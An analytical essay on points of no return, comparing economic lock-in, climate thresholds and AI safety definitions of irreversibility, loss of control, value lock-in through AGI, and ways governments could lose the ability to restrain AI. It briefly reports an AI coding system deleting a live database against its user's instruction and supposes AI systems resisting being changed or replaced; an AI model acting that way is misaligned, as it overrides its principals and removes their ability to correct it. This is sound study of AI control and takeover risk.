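Liebowitz and Margolis classify errors by what people could have known, so new information can move an error from one class to another. Choosing A is regrettable but blameless if nobody can tell that it is the worse choice until the market has locked in. The same error becomes avoidable if someone finds out earlier and can act.

Arthur's second example shows how much timing matters. Suppose a government learns that B will be better in the long run and pays people to adopt it until B can attract them unaided. Before anyone has chosen, this takes 20 subsidised adopters and costs 63. After 50 people have chosen A, it takes 37 and costs 207. After 100, it takes 54 and costs 435. The same information loses value as more people adopt A, and it has no value if nobody believes it or if the people who believe it have no money to spend.

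The information may also arrive late because of how people acquire it. The economist Robin Cowan modelled a choice between technologies whose merits nobody knows at first. People learn how good a technology is by using it, but using it also improves it, so a technology tried early builds a lead while its rivals remain untested. In simulations for *Backing the Wrong Horse*, the dissertation behind this work, when use improved the technologies faster, the market locked in sooner, leaving less time to find out which was better, and was more likely to lock in to an inferior one.

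### A lock-in that lasted

Cowan's case was the nuclear reactor. In the 1950s engineers had several promising designs, which differed in how they cooled the fuel and slowed the neutrons. Britain and France built reactors with graphite and gas, and Canada used heavy water. The US Navy chose ordinary "light" water because it wanted a compact reactor for submarines. When the American government wanted a civilian power station quickly, it adapted a naval design for the plant at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, which began producing electricity in 1957. American support helped sell light-water reactors in Europe, and in the 1960s General Electric and Westinghouse offered complete plants at fixed prices and took heavy losses on them. By the end of that decade France had given up its own design for the American one. Light-water reactors still dominate the world's nuclear industry.

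Cowan thought the evidence was mounting that light water was the inferior technology. This is hard to establish, because the other designs never received as much money or operating experience. Liebowitz and Margolis argue more generally that nobody can prove or refute a claim about what an untried path would have taught us. This uncertainty helps sustain the lock-in, because a country that wanted to switch would have to pay for a new generation of prototypes, suppliers, engineers and safety rules in return for a benefit that nobody can measure beforehand. Canada kept its heavy-water reactors, so a government could avoid the lock-in if it was willing to support its own industry for decades.

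### Two that people undid

Arthur's 1983 paper begins with an imaginary island where cars have just arrived and drivers may use either side of the road. Once most drivers use one side, a small payment won't persuade anyone to switch, since a driver who switches alone will crash. Sweden was in this position until 1967. It drove on the left, although Norway and Finland drove on the right and most Swedish cars had their steering wheels on the left, which made overtaking dangerous. Voters rejected a change by about five to one in a 1955 referendum, but parliament approved it in 1963, and the whole country switched to driving on the right at five in the morning on 3 September 1967.

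The change was possible because one authority controlled the entire road network and could set a single moment for everyone, so no driver had to go first. It spent four years preparing junctions, signs, buses and the public, and kept most private cars off the roads for several hours before the change. People already knew that driving on the right worked because the neighbouring countries did it. Waiting would have made the job larger, since car ownership was rising quickly.

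Ozone-depleting chemicals were a harder case because no single government could act for the world. Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would break down the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, but other uses continued to grow. In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, and two years later governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol. At first it required rich countries only to halve their use of the main CFCs. Later amendments required them to phase out these chemicals completely by 1996, and developing countries to do so by 2010.

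Fairly few companies made CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, came to support international limits. Substitutes were feasible, and the treaty created a market for them by guaranteeing that CFCs would be phased out. Restrictions on trade with countries outside the treaty removed much of the advantage of staying out, and a fund paid poorer countries' conversion costs. Governments did not have to settle everything in 1987 because they could tighten the timetable as the evidence improved, which they did. As Liebowitz and Margolis would expect, companies that owned the better alternative had an incentive to sell it, but only after governments had made CFCs unsellable.

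The 1974 warning came early enough to save most of the ozone layer, but not to prevent the damage over Antarctica. Rich countries gave up CFCs less than a decade after signing the treaty, but the chemicals stay in the air for decades. In 2022 an assessment led by the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme estimated that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica, roughly seventy years after rich countries gave up the chemicals.

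## How does AI safety research define irreversibility?

AI safety researchers write mostly about losses that last for as long as anyone can foresee, unlike the damage to the ozone layer, which should recover, though it will take decades. They disagree about what would be lost, with answers ranging from humanity's entire future to the ability to switch off a single machine. Kokotajlo defined his point of no return as the loss of people's ability to reduce the risk, which leaves open what the risk is.

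### Losing the whole future

In 2013 the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that threatens the early extinction of intelligent life from Earth or the "permanent and drastic destruction" of its potential for desirable development. Ord's narrower definition refers to humanity's potential. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes both and adopts Ord's, because most of the debate is about what happens to people.

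Both definitions describe the permanent loss of everything that people and their descendants could have gone on to do. A war that killed half the world's population would not qualify if the survivors could rebuild, but a comfortable society that could never improve again might.

The two definitions can lead to different conclusions if AI systems replace humanity. Someone who counts such systems as intelligent life from Earth, and thinks they would build something good, could say that potential had survived under Bostrom's definition, but it would be lost under Ord's.

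In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), published by Forethought, the philosopher William MacAskill argues that human extinction may not permanently end civilisation. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually rebuild civilisation. If none did, he puts the chance that aliens would one day settle this part of the universe at around 50 per cent. On those figures, the chance that our region stays empty is less than a quarter. The figures are guesses, since nobody knows how often intelligence evolves, but the argument doesn't depend on the exact numbers.

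MacAskill makes a similar point about an AI takeover. The AI systems would probably go on building their own civilisation, so anyone who calls the takeover a permanent loss must believe that civilisation would be worse than ours. He expects most readers to believe this, but it is a value judgement that evidence about reversibility can't settle.

### How values could be locked in

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. In *AGI and Lock-in*, which Forethought dates to October 2022, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman say that a feature of the world becomes locked in when its long-run form goes from notably uncertain to much less uncertain. Global value lock-in happens when powerful actors who might have adopted many different values all come to hold values from a much smaller set and are very unlikely to adopt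 any others. Everyone who would have wanted something outside that set loses out, including people not yet born.

The definition by Finnveden and his co-authors differs from the economists' lock-in, in which leaving becomes more and more expensive. It also differs from a definition by Stafforini and Vandermerwe (2023), quoted in *What is lock in*, which requires some property of the world to be very likely to hold for a very long time. Finnveden and his co-authors don't require anything to stay the same. If one country came to dominate the world after building AGI, its system of government might change many times, but its having won instead of another country could still narrow what the distant future might be like.

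Forethought illustrates the mechanism with an imaginary government that dominates the world and wants its constitution to last forever. In the past, such a government would have failed because its officials died, their successors interpreted the constitution differently, and rebels or foreign rivals eventually overthrew it. AGI might remove each of these obstacles.

The government trains an AGI to understand the constitution and to have its enforcement as a goal, then stores copies of the weights in several places. Stored data decays, but a computer can compare the copies and restore any damaged part by majority vote. Suppose a model has a trillion weights of 16 bits each, and every bit has a one in a million chance of flipping on a given day. A single copy would gain about 16 million errors a day. With nine copies, compared and repaired daily, an error survives only if at least five copies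 have the same bit wrong, and the chance of even one such error in a million years is less than one in a million. This calculation assumes the copies fail independently, so they have to be in different places, because a shared software fault or a saboteur with access to all nine could ruin them together.

Next, the government gives the AGI power to enforce the constitution. The AGI might run the country itself, or the government might build every military and police system to obey the constitution. Those systems would also refer disputes to the AGI and stop anyone from building disloyal machines. Because the systems would learn as they worked and might drift from their original goals, the government would periodically reload the stored original to check them. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to say what the American constitution means.

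The last obstacle is an outside challenger, which a government that dominates the world doesn't have. Several governments could also last side by side if defence became much easier than attack, or if they signed a treaty that AI systems on both sides enforced. Such a treaty would require each side to verify what the other's systems were built to do, which nobody can yet do reliably.

MacAskill adds other ways a regime could survive the turnover of generations. Rulers might stop their own ageing, or copy their minds and fill the government with the copies. They might also design their successors and subjects, and subjects designed to approve of their rulers would not need surveillance.

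All of this requires the government to give an AGI exactly the goal it intends, and researchers lack reliable alignment methods for doing that. If they never develop them, a government is less likely to lock in its own values and more likely to lose control of the AGI, which might then preserve values that nobody chose.

### Would it really last?

MacAskill argues that the effects of what we do today could last, even though past empires, religions and constitutions have come and gone. In his view, past change is a poor guide to a world in which its causes have stopped. A roulette ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins, but it always comes to rest in some slot. He expects causes of change such as death, unforeseen inventions and foreign rivals to matter less and less as technology matures.

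He also thinks rulers don't need permanent control at the start. A government secure for ten years might use that time to secure the next twenty, and then the next forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". The point of no return could therefore come well before anyone has the technology for permanent control. Whether a government can keep extending its rule this way depends on how quickly its risk of losing power falls. The table compares three governments, each with about a 5 per cent chance of losing power in its first decade.

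| Risk of losing power | Chance of still ruling after 1,270 years | After 1.3 million years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% every year | 0.2% | Practically zero |
| 5% in each period, with periods of 10, 20, 40 years and so on | 70% | 42% |
| The same periods, but the risk also halves each time | 90% | 90% |

A government whose risk stays at 0.5 per cent a year is almost certain to be gone within a couple of thousand years, although at first it looks as secure as the other two. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, it would need a steady risk of less than one in a million a year. So claims of near-permanence assume that the yearly risk will fall to almost nothing, and no human institution has lasted long enough to test that assumption.

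MacAskill's historical examples are better evidence that rulers try to entrench themselves than that they succeed. The Albigensian Crusade, which began in 1209, was a success of a kind, since Catharism had disappeared from Europe by 1350. But Mary I of England burned Protestants to restore the Catholic Church, and within a few years Elizabeth I had outlawed the Catholic Mass. The Khmer Rouge purged Cambodia but ruled it for less than four years. MacAskill would answer that none of these rulers had AGI. That is true, but his argument then depends on a technology that nobody has yet used to entrench themselves.

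In Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”*, Holden Karnofsky named lock-in as one of the weakest parts of his case that this century could be the most important in history. He had suggested that advanced AI could lead to societies that stay stable for billions of years, but he conceded that his discussion was "pretty hand-wavy" and had no thorough technical report behind it. Riedel, whose informal notes Karnofsky had relied on, later co-wrote *AGI and Lock-in*, which partly filled that gap.

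MacAskill's own estimate is more modest than "forever" suggests. He expects the variance in the value of the future, a measure of how widely the possible outcomes are spread, to fall by about a third this century. If the only possible futures were one good and one bad, each equally likely, that fall would shift the odds to about 79 to 21. This would be a momentous change, but the less likely future would still have about a one in five chance.

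Lock-in is not necessarily bad. MacAskill thinks America's founders may already have made some of their liberal values last for an extremely long time. He also notes that leaving values open to change can look reckless to the people who hold them, since a later fascist government might permanently impose its own. People who fear premature restriction can reply that a world authority strong enough to prevent every AI catastrophe would need surveillance and enforcement powers that it could also use to entrench itself.

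### Loss of control in degrees

Finnveden and his co-authors focus on which values prevail, whereas definitions of loss of control concern whether anyone can still direct AI systems. Two of the most widely negotiated definitions differ. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report describes AI systems that operate outside anyone's control with "no clear path to regaining control".

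In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the safety organisation Apollo Research, compare the two definitions using the case of an AI coding system that wiped a company's live database after its user had told it not to change anything. On a literal reading, the case falls under the European definition because the user had failed to direct the system reliably, but not under the other one, because regaining control was easy. Stix and colleagues doubt that the code's drafters meant to include such cases, since the code treats loss of control as a systemic risk, meaning one with a significant effect on the European market.

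To address this, they divide control failures into degrees, according to severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). A deviation, such as the wiped database, does limited damage and is easy to contain. Bounded loss of control does great damage and is difficult to contain, but people eventually succeed. Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, and human extinction is the main example.

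Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works to see which degree of loss of control other researchers had in mind, and found 40 scenarios. Only 12 were detailed enough to estimate their economic cost, which ranged from $30 billion to $550 trillion. All 12 were above $1.4 billion, the line the review draws between a deviation and a loss of control, based on a US government threshold for cyberattacks of national importance. Eight were bounded losses of control and four were strict.

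Stix and colleagues had too little information to estimate persistence separately from severity, so they used the same cost figure for both. Their measure is therefore a better guide to severity than to irreversibility. A disaster that cost a trillion dollars in an afternoon and then stopped would rank as highly persistent, while a low-cost one that nobody could ever stop would rank as short-lived. They acknowledge the problem and call for research on cases where severity and persistence differ. Their definition of persistence also considers only whether further harm can be stopped, not whether past harm can be repaired.

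They also leave out human disempowerment because its effects are too uncertain to quantify. If everyone survived in comfort under machines that nobody could overrule, the loss of control could be permanent, but it would not appear on their chart.

### Exposed before anything goes wrong

The *Playbook* also calls the period before a loss of control a "state of vulnerability". In this state, an advanced AI system has the abilities, resources, access and permissions to cause a loss of control, or could get them by itself, and only a trigger is missing. People may create this state by giving a system broad powers in, say, a power grid or an army, or the system may create it by getting around its limits. Stix and colleagues compare it to sitting on a powder keg. Everything may be working well, and nobody has yet been harmed.

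They think a loss of control could be triggered by misalignment or by "pure malfunction", in which a system fails for some unforeseen reason. Better alignment methods would not remove the risk of pure malfunction, so they conclude that a society in this state will probably lose control sooner or later. A 1 per cent chance each year does add up to 63 per cent over a century, but only if the yearly risk stays constant. Most malfunctions are also harmless. In their own example, older GPT models were asked what a rare string of characters meant and explained the word "distribute" instead. For the conclusion to follow, a malfunction has to occur in a system with dangerous capabilities, take a dangerous form and get past every safeguard.

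A state of vulnerability is not necessarily past the point of no return, because people can leave it as long as they can still withdraw the permissions they gave the system. Stix and colleagues expect commercial and military pressure to make withdrawing them unattractive, and they recommend safeguards to prevent harm for as long as the state lasts. They warn that people may not know whether the safeguards are working or the system has not failed yet. They also call loss of control a "creeping problem", since it may be hard to say when control was lost.

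### Harm that builds up

Kasirzadeh distinguishes two views of how an existential catastrophe could happen. Ord describes a true existential catastrophe as a "single decisive event", which Kasirzadeh calls the decisive view. In its standard scenario, a superintelligent system with a harmless-sounding goal, such as making paperclips, seizes the resources that people need to live. On the accumulative view, many smaller harms, including disinformation, cyberattacks, mass surveillance and lost jobs, could weaken institutions until a modest shock causes an irreversible collapse.

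The final loss is the same on the decisive and accumulative views, but the last chance to prevent it comes at different times. On the decisive view, that chance comes before one identifiable event, perhaps the release of one system. The accumulative view resembles the tipping equation, in which smaller and smaller shocks could tip the system while the pressure was still below its threshold. An investigator would easily find the final shock, but might miss the years in which the system became vulnerable to a shock of that size.

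Kasirzadeh doesn't try to locate the critical thresholds. Small harms can also provoke repairs, as the damage to the ozone layer did. Suppose AI takes five points a year from a society whose resilience starts at 100, and each year the society repairs a fifth of the accumulated damage. The damage levels off at 25 points without a collapse. If the society repairs only a twentieth each year, the damage climbs towards 100 points. AI does the same harm each year in both cases and only the repair rate differs, so the accumulative view is most plausible for harms that weaken the capacity for repair, such as the loss of a trusted press or independent courts.

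### Unable or unwilling

Some writers on AI risk also distinguish a hard point of no return, when AI systems can prevent humanity from shutting them down, from a soft one, when people still could but no longer want to. People might not want to because their economies, armies or even romantic relationships have come to depend on AI. These writers tend to think that the soft point will come first and will be about as hard to reverse.

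Critics answer that mass unemployment or a change of government could restore political will, in which case society has not passed a point of no return. Sweden, for example, switched to driving on the right only twelve years after its voters had rejected the idea. Defenders of the soft point reply that they mean a society so captured by AI interests that it has no independent will, which is a stronger condition than a lack of support today. That would be a point of no return, but while it was happening it would be very hard to tell apart from an ordinary political defeat.

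Neither point covers the case where the people in charge could still switch a system off, and would want to if they knew it was misaligned, but have no way of finding out. Some would put the real point of no return there.

*The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) uses one term to cover both inability and unwillingness to reverse a change. It calls a social change "practically irreversible" if nobody can reverse it even with "the will, knowledge, and resources of any motivated group". This builds on an earlier definition of irreversible change as long-lasting, impossible or extremely costly to undo, and involving something that has no equivalent. The paper adds "practically" because it is very hard to show that a change could never be reversed even in theory.

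Their main examples are electricity and nuclear weapons. Abolishing electricity now would probably kill enormous numbers of people by disrupting healthcare and trade. Governments could still do it but don't because of that harm, which makes electricity look more like a soft point than a hard one. Nuclear weapons can be dismantled, as South Africa did with its own, but the knowledge of how to make them lasts, and so does its effect on how great powers calculate the risks of war. A model's weights may follow the same pattern once thousands of people have copies, because a government can close a data centre but can't recall every copy.

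Practically irreversible changes can be good. Few people regret the adoption of electricity, for example. Such changes remove the option of going back, and how much that matters depends on whether people will ever have reason to go back.

### A ruler who could stop

Suppose a single ruler governs the world through AI systems that enforce a constitution and obey the ruler perfectly. The ruler could order them to hold free elections tomorrow, but doesn't want to and almost certainly never will.

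The world's values are locked in under Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's definition, because little doubt remains about which values will govern. They would not be locked in if the term meant a state that nobody can leave, since the ruler could leave it at any time. Forethought rejects that narrower meaning because MacAskill regards rulers who could change course but won't as one of the central cases the term should cover. There has been no loss of control under the International AI Safety Report's definition, because the systems are firmly under someone's control. Under Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's definition, the change is reversible if the ruler counts as a group that might become motivated to reverse it, and practically irreversible if only the ruler's subjects count.

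The ruler has not reached a point of no return, but the subjects passed theirs when they lost their last reasonable chance to stop the ruler from taking control of those systems. That may have been years before the constitution came into force.

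## Is a point of no return a fact about the world or about what people can do?

The ruler and the subjects face the same AI systems but have different points of no return. This raises the question of whether such a point is a fact about the world or only about the plans of whoever is asking. Zack M. Davis raised this question in a comment on Kokotajlo's post. The comment won $100 in the *2020 Review*, in which users of the online forum LessWrong reassess older posts.

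Davis accepted that an outcome can only be prevented before it happens, but objected that the post seemed to commit the mind projection fallacy, which means mistaking a feature of one's own thinking for a feature of the world.

### The ball and the net

Davis gives the example of a one-kilogram ball falling to the ground. When it becomes too late to stop the ball depends on what is available to stop it. Suppose the only means is a net that breaks if the ball's momentum is above some limit. The ball gains 9.8 units of momentum every second, so a net with a limit of 9.8 can stop it during the first second, and a net with a limit of 19.6 can stop it during the first two. If the ball starts 44 metres up, it lands after three seconds with a momentum of about 29.4, so a net with a higher limit than that could stop it at any moment before it lands.

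In the tipping equation, too, stronger corrections still worked when they were made later. Davis also concluded that people can't use the date to decide how strong a net to buy, because the date depends on the net. A government would make this mistake if it chose an AI regulator's powers based on how many years it had left. It would do better to ask how many more years each power would give it.

Davis also argued that people lose influence gradually, with no decisive date. People who are pessimistic about alignment should think that most of their chance has already gone, and Davis saw no reason to expect a simple answer to when. Some of it went when OpenAI launched, some in 1960, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener did not drop everything to work on alignment, and some when the ancient Greeks failed to discover natural selection. Historians could record the exact time of a takeover, but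 to say when people lost the chance to prevent it, they would have to compare a vast number of ways that history might have gone. Davis thought it would be surprising, and would need explaining, if those comparisons all picked out a single event.

### Who "we" are

Kokotajlo replied that he agreed and had not made the mistake. In his post, he writes about the day when "we AI risk reducers" lose the ability to do much, meaning a particular group, or even one person, with some influence today. He also measures the loss from the influence they have now, even if they could have done much more five years ago. The point of no return comes when they have lost most of that present influence, so on this definition it can't already be in the past.

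Davis was not satisfied. The post mentions that influence might fade over several years only near the end, as a possibility to keep in mind. Davis regards gradual loss as the reality and any single date as an approximation, and thought the post's title implied the opposite. Davis was also wary of writers who accept a criticism but say they never made the error, since someone who had fully understood the point would usually have written something different. Kokotajlo thought that most readers already knew a point of no return is relative, and that its relativity mattered little to his argument.

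Another reader agreed that it makes no sense to treat the point as a single moment, but suggested reading it charitably, as a simplified model that separates the chance to prevent an outcome from the outcome itself. Davis replied that the two of them had no substantive disagreement, and did not expect Kokotajlo to disagree either, but thought that an author who uses a simplified model should say so. The reader had also argued that people need concepts for the period between now and a takeover to work out which plans would succeed, and had pointed out that on a loose enough meaning of "could" there is almost never a point of no return, because anyone could type in the source code of a safe superintelligent AI. But nobody knows what to type. In the same sense, a person stuck behind a door with a four-digit keypad could open it immediately, but without the code, five guesses give them a one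 in 2,000 chance.

What an actor knows therefore has to count as part of what it can do, so its chance of success can rise as it learns more. A commenter on the post expected people to know more, and so be able to do more, in later years, which is a reason not to assume that influence can only decline.

Davis is right about the logic, but a date can depend on who is asking without being a matter of opinion. The time of the last train home depends on where you live, but it is still a fact. Similarly, once we know the strength of the net, physics determines the deadline for catching the ball. A point of no return is a fact about how the world would respond to what a particular actor can do, although people choose which actor and outcome to ask about and what chance of success is good enough.

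### When political will comes back

At the soft point of no return, people could still turn AI systems off but no longer want to. This is a harder case for this view because political will can return. One reader of *AI timelines and points of no return* suggested that even without an election, an authoritarian leader might decide to stop the technology and make the state carry out the decision. The reader conceded that four years between elections is a very long time at the present speed of AI development, and that such efforts might fail anyway.

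People do revise their estimates of political will. Kokotajlo and his co-authors have since proposed *AI 2040: Plan A*, a set of policies for delaying superintelligence, and according to Lawfare, he has already changed his estimate of how likely policymakers are to adopt it.

A good forecast would already include the possibility that political will returns. Suppose an actor has little support today, and its chance of success is 30 per cent, allowing for a later change of mood. The probability that this chance climbs back to 50 per cent can't be more than 60 per cent. If that probability were 80 per cent, half of those recoveries would end in success, so the chance today would be at least 40 per cent. By the same reasoning, an actor whose chance has fallen to 5 per cent has at most a 10 per cent probability of ever returning to 50. So nobody can be certain that a point of no return has passed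 while opinion can still shift, but people can be more confident the further the chance has fallen. This assumes that the forecasts are sound, and sound political forecasts are hard to make.

Political will also has to return while people can still act on it. Suppose that support for a correction has a 15 per cent chance of returning each year, and that the correction would then work as long as AI systems could still be switched off. If the systems will become impossible to switch off in ten years, support has about an 80 per cent chance of returning in time. The chance is 56 per cent with five years left and 48 per cent with four. If the point of no return is when the chance of a successful correction falls below 50 per cent, it therefore comes more than four years before people lose the physical ability to switch the systems off.

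### A definition in five parts

A forecaster who gives a 20 per cent chance that the point of no return will pass within five years needs some way of telling, five years later, whether it did. That requires a definition with five parts:

- the actor who would carry out the correction, such as a company, a regulator or a group of governments
- the actions available to that actor, given what it knows and what it could learn or become able to do in time
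- the outcome to avoid
- the lowest acceptable chance of success
- the highest acceptable cost, including any harm that the correction itself would do.

The point of no return is then the last time the actor has an option that is likely enough to work and doesn't require giving up too much.

The definition should include how hard a change is to reverse, because few changes are strictly impossible to reverse. *Hard-to-reverse decisions destroy option value*, an essay written for the effective altruism movement, treats reversibility as a matter of degree and gives the example of dyeing a white cloth black. A dyer may be able to bleach the cloth again, but this takes more work than dyeing it and can ruin the fabric. The essay applies the idea to two decisions the movement could make, adopting an explicitly political brand and growing large. It concludes that under high uncertainty there is often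 reason to avoid or delay such decisions. This advice applies both to developing AI and to controlling it. A company can't easily take back a model whose weights it has published, and citizens may find it just as hard to take back emergency powers they gave a government to control AI.

If every option counted, however harmful, a state with nuclear weapons might not reach a point of no return until very late, since it could always threaten war to stop a rival's AI project. Most people would say things had gone wrong long before that was the only option left.

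### A worked example

Suppose one government acting alone and an alliance of governments both want to prevent the same loss of control. The table gives invented figures for each one's chance of success if it begins its correction in a given year.

| Actor | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One government | 60% | 45% | 30% | 15% | 5% |
| Alliance | 80% | 70% | 55% | 35% | 15% |

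If the lowest acceptable chance is 50 per cent, the government's point of no return falls after year 1, while the alliance keeps a 50 per cent chance until year 3. If 10 per cent is enough, the government's point of no return falls after year 4, and the alliance has not reached its own even in year 5. By the 50 per cent standard, two people who disagree in year 2 about whether it is too late could both be right, if one means the government and the other means the alliance. The government might still have time to help form the alliance.

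A limit on what people will pay can make the point of no return come earlier. Suppose the alliance's correction would cost its members 1 per cent of a year's income if they began in year 1, 2 per cent in year 2 and 4 per cent in year 3. If they refuse to pay more than 2 per cent, their point of no return comes at the end of year 2, even though a correction begun in year 3 would still be more likely than not to succeed.

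The lowest acceptable chance need not be arbitrary either. An attempt is worthwhile if its chance of success, multiplied by the harm it would prevent, is greater than its cost. If the attempt costs 10 units whether or not it works, and the harm would be 100, any chance above 10 per cent is enough. A sceptic who sees only a one in five chance that the danger is real would count the expected harm as 20, and would want a chance of success above 50 per cent. With the figures for the single government, a worried person who uses the 10 per cent threshold places the point of no return after year 4, and the sceptic places it after year 1. They disagree only about the danger, not about what the government can do. The sceptic's date is earlier, oddly, because for the sceptic passing the point means that a correction is no longer worth its cost, even though disaster may still be unlikely.

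The example also shows a weakness in measuring the loss from present influence, as Kokotajlo does. His method suits people planning their careers, who can use only the influence they still have. But the date it gives for the point of no return moves later each time someone applies it. Suppose the point is the last year in which the government keeps at least half of its present chance. Someone judging in year 1, when the chance is 60 per cent, would choose year 3. Someone judging in year 3, when it is 30 per cent, would choose year 4. People could keep concluding that they had time left until they had almost no influence. Using a fixed standard or measuring every loss from the same starting date avoids this.

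### The three fields compared

Climate science, economics and AI safety research would each fill in the five parts differently, and they leave different ones blank.

| | Climate science | Economics of lock-in | AI safety research |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes? | The state of an ice sheet, forest or ocean current | Which technology or standard people use | Who can direct AI systems, and whose values prevail |
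| What makes return hard? | Self-reinforcing change, hysteresis and slow natural recovery | Each new adopter makes leaving more expensive | Dependence on AI, copies that nobody can recall, and opposition from those in power |
| Is the threshold physical or chosen? | Physical, if there is one, but people choose the timescale that counts as irreversible | It follows from people's tastes and the gains from adoption; a government chooses how much it will pay to reverse the result | Mostly chosen, because people decide what counts as control or as a reasonable chance |
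| Does cost count? | Not in the IPCC's definition | Yes, it is central | In some definitions |
| Can the system resist correction? | No, although change may continue by itself | Owners and suppliers can, but Arthur's model leaves them out | Yes, both AI systems and their owners might |

The IPCC's definition names no actor, which makes it easier for scientists to agree on, but a government can't use it alone to work out how long it has to act. Economists give the clearest account of cost, but they usually ask whether people would gain by switching, and a population that has lost power over its machines may be unable to switch even if it would gain enormously. Definitions of existential risk in AI safety research are precise about the outcome but give little detail about who might still prevent it or what they would have to sacrifice.

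### Where the analogies fail

The most serious flaw in the climate analogy is that companies, and perhaps AI systems, can react to attempts to control them, while an ice sheet can't. A company that expects a ban in two years has a reason to publish its model's weights now, move its computers abroad or spend money on lobbying. A capable AI system with goals of its own might also act to prevent its developers from changing or replacing it. Safeguards therefore have to allow for opponents who look for the weakest part, as bank robbers do with a vault.

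If others resist, the chance of success depends on how they respond to the attempt. Suppose the alliance calculated its figures assuming no opposition, and that opposition would reduce each of them by a third. Its chance would be 53 per cent in year 1 and 47 per cent in year 2, so by the 50 per cent standard its point of no return would come after year 1 instead of year 3. The alliance might not find this out until it tried, because opponents gain from hiding what they can do. The success of an earlier correction that met no opposition would be weak evidence that the next one will succeed.

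Setting a public threshold can have a similar effect. If a government says it will step in once AI systems reach a certain level of ability, developers may hide how close their systems are or hurry to become indispensable before then. Coral reefs don't react to what is published about them, so climate scientists can publish their best estimate of a reef's threshold without making it wrong.

Economists know about owners who defend their position, and Liebowitz and Margolis built much of their case on owners who promote a better alternative. But a typewriter company could influence its customers only through the deal it offered, whereas AI might let its owners watch people, persuade each of them individually and overrule them by force. Economic lock-in also assumes that people can switch if they are willing to pay. They might not have that choice under a government that controlled its police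 and army through AI systems, as in Forethought's example.

The other two fields also have evidence that AI safety research lacks. Climate scientists can study past abrupt changes and test their models against physical laws, and economists can study the history of keyboards and reactors. Nobody has observed a society pass a point of no return because of AI, so any estimates of the chances of success used in the definition are currently mostly guesses.

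Some of the differences make AI easier to correct than an ice sheet. Companies can replace software in a day, whereas Greenland's ice would take thousands of years to grow back. Few organisations can afford to train the most advanced models, just as few companies made CFCs. Owners also don't always resist correction, as DuPont showed. Whether an AI system resists correction depends partly on how its developers train it, so they may be able to make resistance less likely in advance.

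## Which developments would end governments' ability to restrain AI?

Several governments acting together have more ways to correct the course of AI development than anyone else. The most powerful is restraint, meaning limits on the training, release or use of advanced AI, up to a halt. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) asks what could take that option away before governments decide to use it.

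Peter Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours halting AI development. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its research, the only course without an unacceptably high risk of catastrophe is to build an "off switch" for AI development and then probably use it. Barnett asks whether governments could restrain AI, not whether they should, so people who reject MIRI's position can still accept much of his argument. But a researcher who favoured a milder policy might have tested a less demanding form of restraint.

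### The regime

Barnett assumes an agreement like the one in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, also at MIRI. States would ban any training run that used more than a set amount of computation. To enforce the ban, they would gather all but the smallest clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, check what the chips were doing, and track new chips from the factory. They would also verify one another's compliance and restrict research that could weaken the limit, such as work on more efficient training.

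People could keep using today's models, because Barnett does not consider them "catastrophically dangerous". The term covers models that could directly cause catastrophic harm, substantially help to develop others that could, or be modified to do either.

The regime concentrates on training because training a model is much easier to find than running one. A frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, but a few chips can run it afterwards. Suppose the world has 20 million AI chips. They could form at most 200 clusters of 100,000, which inspectors could plausibly visit, or 2.5 million clusters of eight, too many for them to visit.

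### Fifteen pathways

Barnett describes fifteen ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, sorts them into four groups, and rates how hard each would be to reverse. The ratings are judgements and do not include probabilities.

| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | | Governments can't track existing chips; they can't track new production | Someone defeats the monitoring of chips |
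| Training limits | Algorithms keep improving; new methods need far less training computation | Distributed training; restrictions on research fail | |
| Dangerous models | Someone develops one; someone releases one; someone releases one that can run autonomously | | |
| Politics | | Society depends on AI or the public supports it; the balance of power between states changes | AI companies gain influence; states refuse verification; threats against violators aren't credible |

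Barnett rates five pathways as almost impossible to reverse, six as difficult to reverse and four as reversible. None of the political pathways is among those rated almost impossible to reverse.

Governments could lose track of AI chips if smugglers move them, states stockpile them before a ban, or armies refuse to open their data centres to inspectors. New production is easier to track because a handful of factories make nearly all advanced AI chips, and new manufacturing processes have historically taken decades to mature. If states stopped trusting chip monitoring, they could switch the chips off and let rivals inspect them, but would lose the benefits of using AI.

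Limits on training fail if developers can build a dangerous model with less computation than the limits allow, or on many small clusters that nobody monitors. Models can also become more capable by running for longer on each problem, which a limit on training does not restrict. Governments could interview researchers about their work, but researchers can move abroad, and interviews would achieve much less if AI systems did the research.

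The political pathways would make governments less willing or able to agree to restrain AI. They range from lobbying to a war between the United States and China, which would make even basic diplomacy on AI infeasible.

The ratings cover each pathway separately, which can make the reversible ones look safer than they are. According to Barnett, eight of the other pathways could directly lead to someone developing a dangerous model. One is states refusing to accept verification. A new government can reverse that refusal in a day, but it can't undo the training of a model built in the meantime.

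### Why some losses are harder to undo

Chips are physical objects that need power and cooling. A government that has lost track of them can still search for them, buy them back or wait for them to become obsolete. Barnett therefore rates the loss as difficult to reverse, although he adds that very wide proliferation might be effectively irreversible.

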